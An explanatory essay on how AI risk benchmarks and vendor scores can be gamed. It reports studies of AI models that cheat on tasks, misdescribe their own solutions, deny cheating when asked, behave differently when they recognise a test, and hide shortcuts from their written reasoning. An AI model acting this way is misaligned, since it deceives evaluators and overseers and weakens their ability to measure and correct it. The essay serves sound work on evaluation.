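A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with general capability. If a more capable agent invents fewer refund policies, the retailer benefits whether or not the vendor was trying to make it safer. But an insurer that discounts premiums for higher scores on such a benchmark may be rewarding an upgrade the vendor had already planned. The insurer would change vendors' behaviour more by rewarding results on tests that models don't pass simply by becoming more capable.

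*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Without such tests, a vendor can't tell whether its latest change improved the product or the score rose by chance because of the prompts used.

### Choosing which version to submit

Vendors can also improve a score by testing many versions and publishing the best. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of language models in 2025, visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers, and the site calculates the ranking from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

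Suppose 27 versions of Agent X are equally good and each gets a score with a typical error of 4 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the advantage from choosing the highest-scoring one was real. But the version that came second on the leaderboard was an experimental one adjusted for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd when the site later tested it.

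Singh and colleagues also found that a few large developers received a big share of the site's data, with OpenAI and Google getting about 20 percent each. The site's operators disputed several of the findings, saying that all developers could test privately and that the paper exaggerated the advantage of doing so.

Whoever is right in the dispute, buyers of AI agents need to know whether the vendor submitted the same version it sells and how many other versions it tried. RiskRubric's confidence index doesn't count a vendor's earlier attempts.

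Complaints about scores that don't match ordinary use have continued. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) described a report that Google's new model did worse in practice than its impressive benchmark results suggested. Google rejected the criticism. Users may have given the model different tasks from those in the benchmark, so such a gap need not come from gaming.

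### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal US limit of nitrogen oxides. Someone at Volkswagen had to plan that deception, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training includes many artificial tasks and plenty of text about tests.

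*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. By mid-2026, Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The findings came from the company Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

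Recognising a test biases a model's score only if the model also behaves differently as a result, and the change may not be in the expected direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests concerned agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

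Hsu and Arnesen think the models often misunderstood what the tests were for. A model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and push past a warning to finish the job. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. In an experiment, telling the model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them in the opposite direction.

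In another experiment, merely mentioning a test had a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Some runs began with an extra line identifying the task as part of a benchmark.

| Model | Cheated without the extra line | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

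The newer model cheated less in both conditions, so it had improved on this task. But a rater who announced the test would have measured a failure rate for Fable 5.2 almost five times lower than one who didn't. peralice calls the work tentative. It took only a couple of days, and the table covers one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference.

The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time across a larger benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model. At first peralice suspected that the graders had wrongly marked some honest answers as cheating, but on closer reading found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions in ways that hid what the code did. A rater who relied on the model's explanations would have given it an even better score.

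In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). By December, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The models may cheat less in general, or they may have learned to recognise tests and behave well only in them, so raters need to check the result against behaviour in real use.

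Some developers make such checks. OpenAI is tracking the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models in use and simulating deployment, as well as running fixed tests. An outside rater usually has no access to real conversations, but it could ask the vendor for a sample with personal details removed and compare the agent's failure rate in that sample with the rate in the rater's own tests.

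### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google is an unusually clear example of a penalty that changed what developers could see more than what the model did. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

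By the end of the run, words connected with cheating appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions had risen by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a fuller account, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

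Suppose those signs track the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts it mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

Anyone counting only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. But the run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

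The finding is about how training changes a model. It applies to vendors only by analogy, because a company doesn't learn by having its parameters adjusted, and its staff can foresee lawsuits or refuse to hide a fault. But vendors have a similar incentive to keep quiet about an incident if reporting it would lower their score. A rater could reduce that incentive by giving credit for prompt disclosure and taking off more points for incidents that someone else reveals.

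### Whether AI scores have changed safety spending

No published study appears to have measured how AI risk scores affect what vendors spend on safety. Nobody has shown that vendors with a premium discount hire more safety engineers, or that they move engineers away from unscored work.

AIUC's founders describe large falls in attack success during certification, which suggests that vendors respond to the tests. But this evidence covers only the attacks AIUC scores, not the rest of a vendor's safety work.

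Stelling and colleagues argue that public ratings may push AI companies to improve, since a poor reputation can make it harder to recruit staff or deal with regulators. They also note that a strong commitment by one company undermines its competitors' claims that the same commitment is impractical. Both effects are plausible, but Stelling and colleagues didn't measure them, and they found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time. A company can also raise its score on written commitments by rewriting a document, which takes far less work than changing how it develops models.

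Changes to a rating could be used to test whether vendors respond to it, as KLD's expansion was for environmental ratings. RiskRubric's second version, for example, adds an excessive agency pillar. If vendors respond to the score, their agents' results on excessive agency should improve faster after the change than their results in areas that neither version covers. Researchers would need to record both sets of results before vendors had time to adapt, and to compare rated products with similar unrated ones.

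They would also need tests that vendors didn't expect, like the one IIHS ran on the passenger's side. If rated agents improved only on the published indicators, vendors would be redirecting effort. If the agents also did better on the hidden tests, vendors would probably be doing more safety work overall. Spending records would help distinguish new work from effort moved from elsewhere, and an insurer could make them a condition of the discount.
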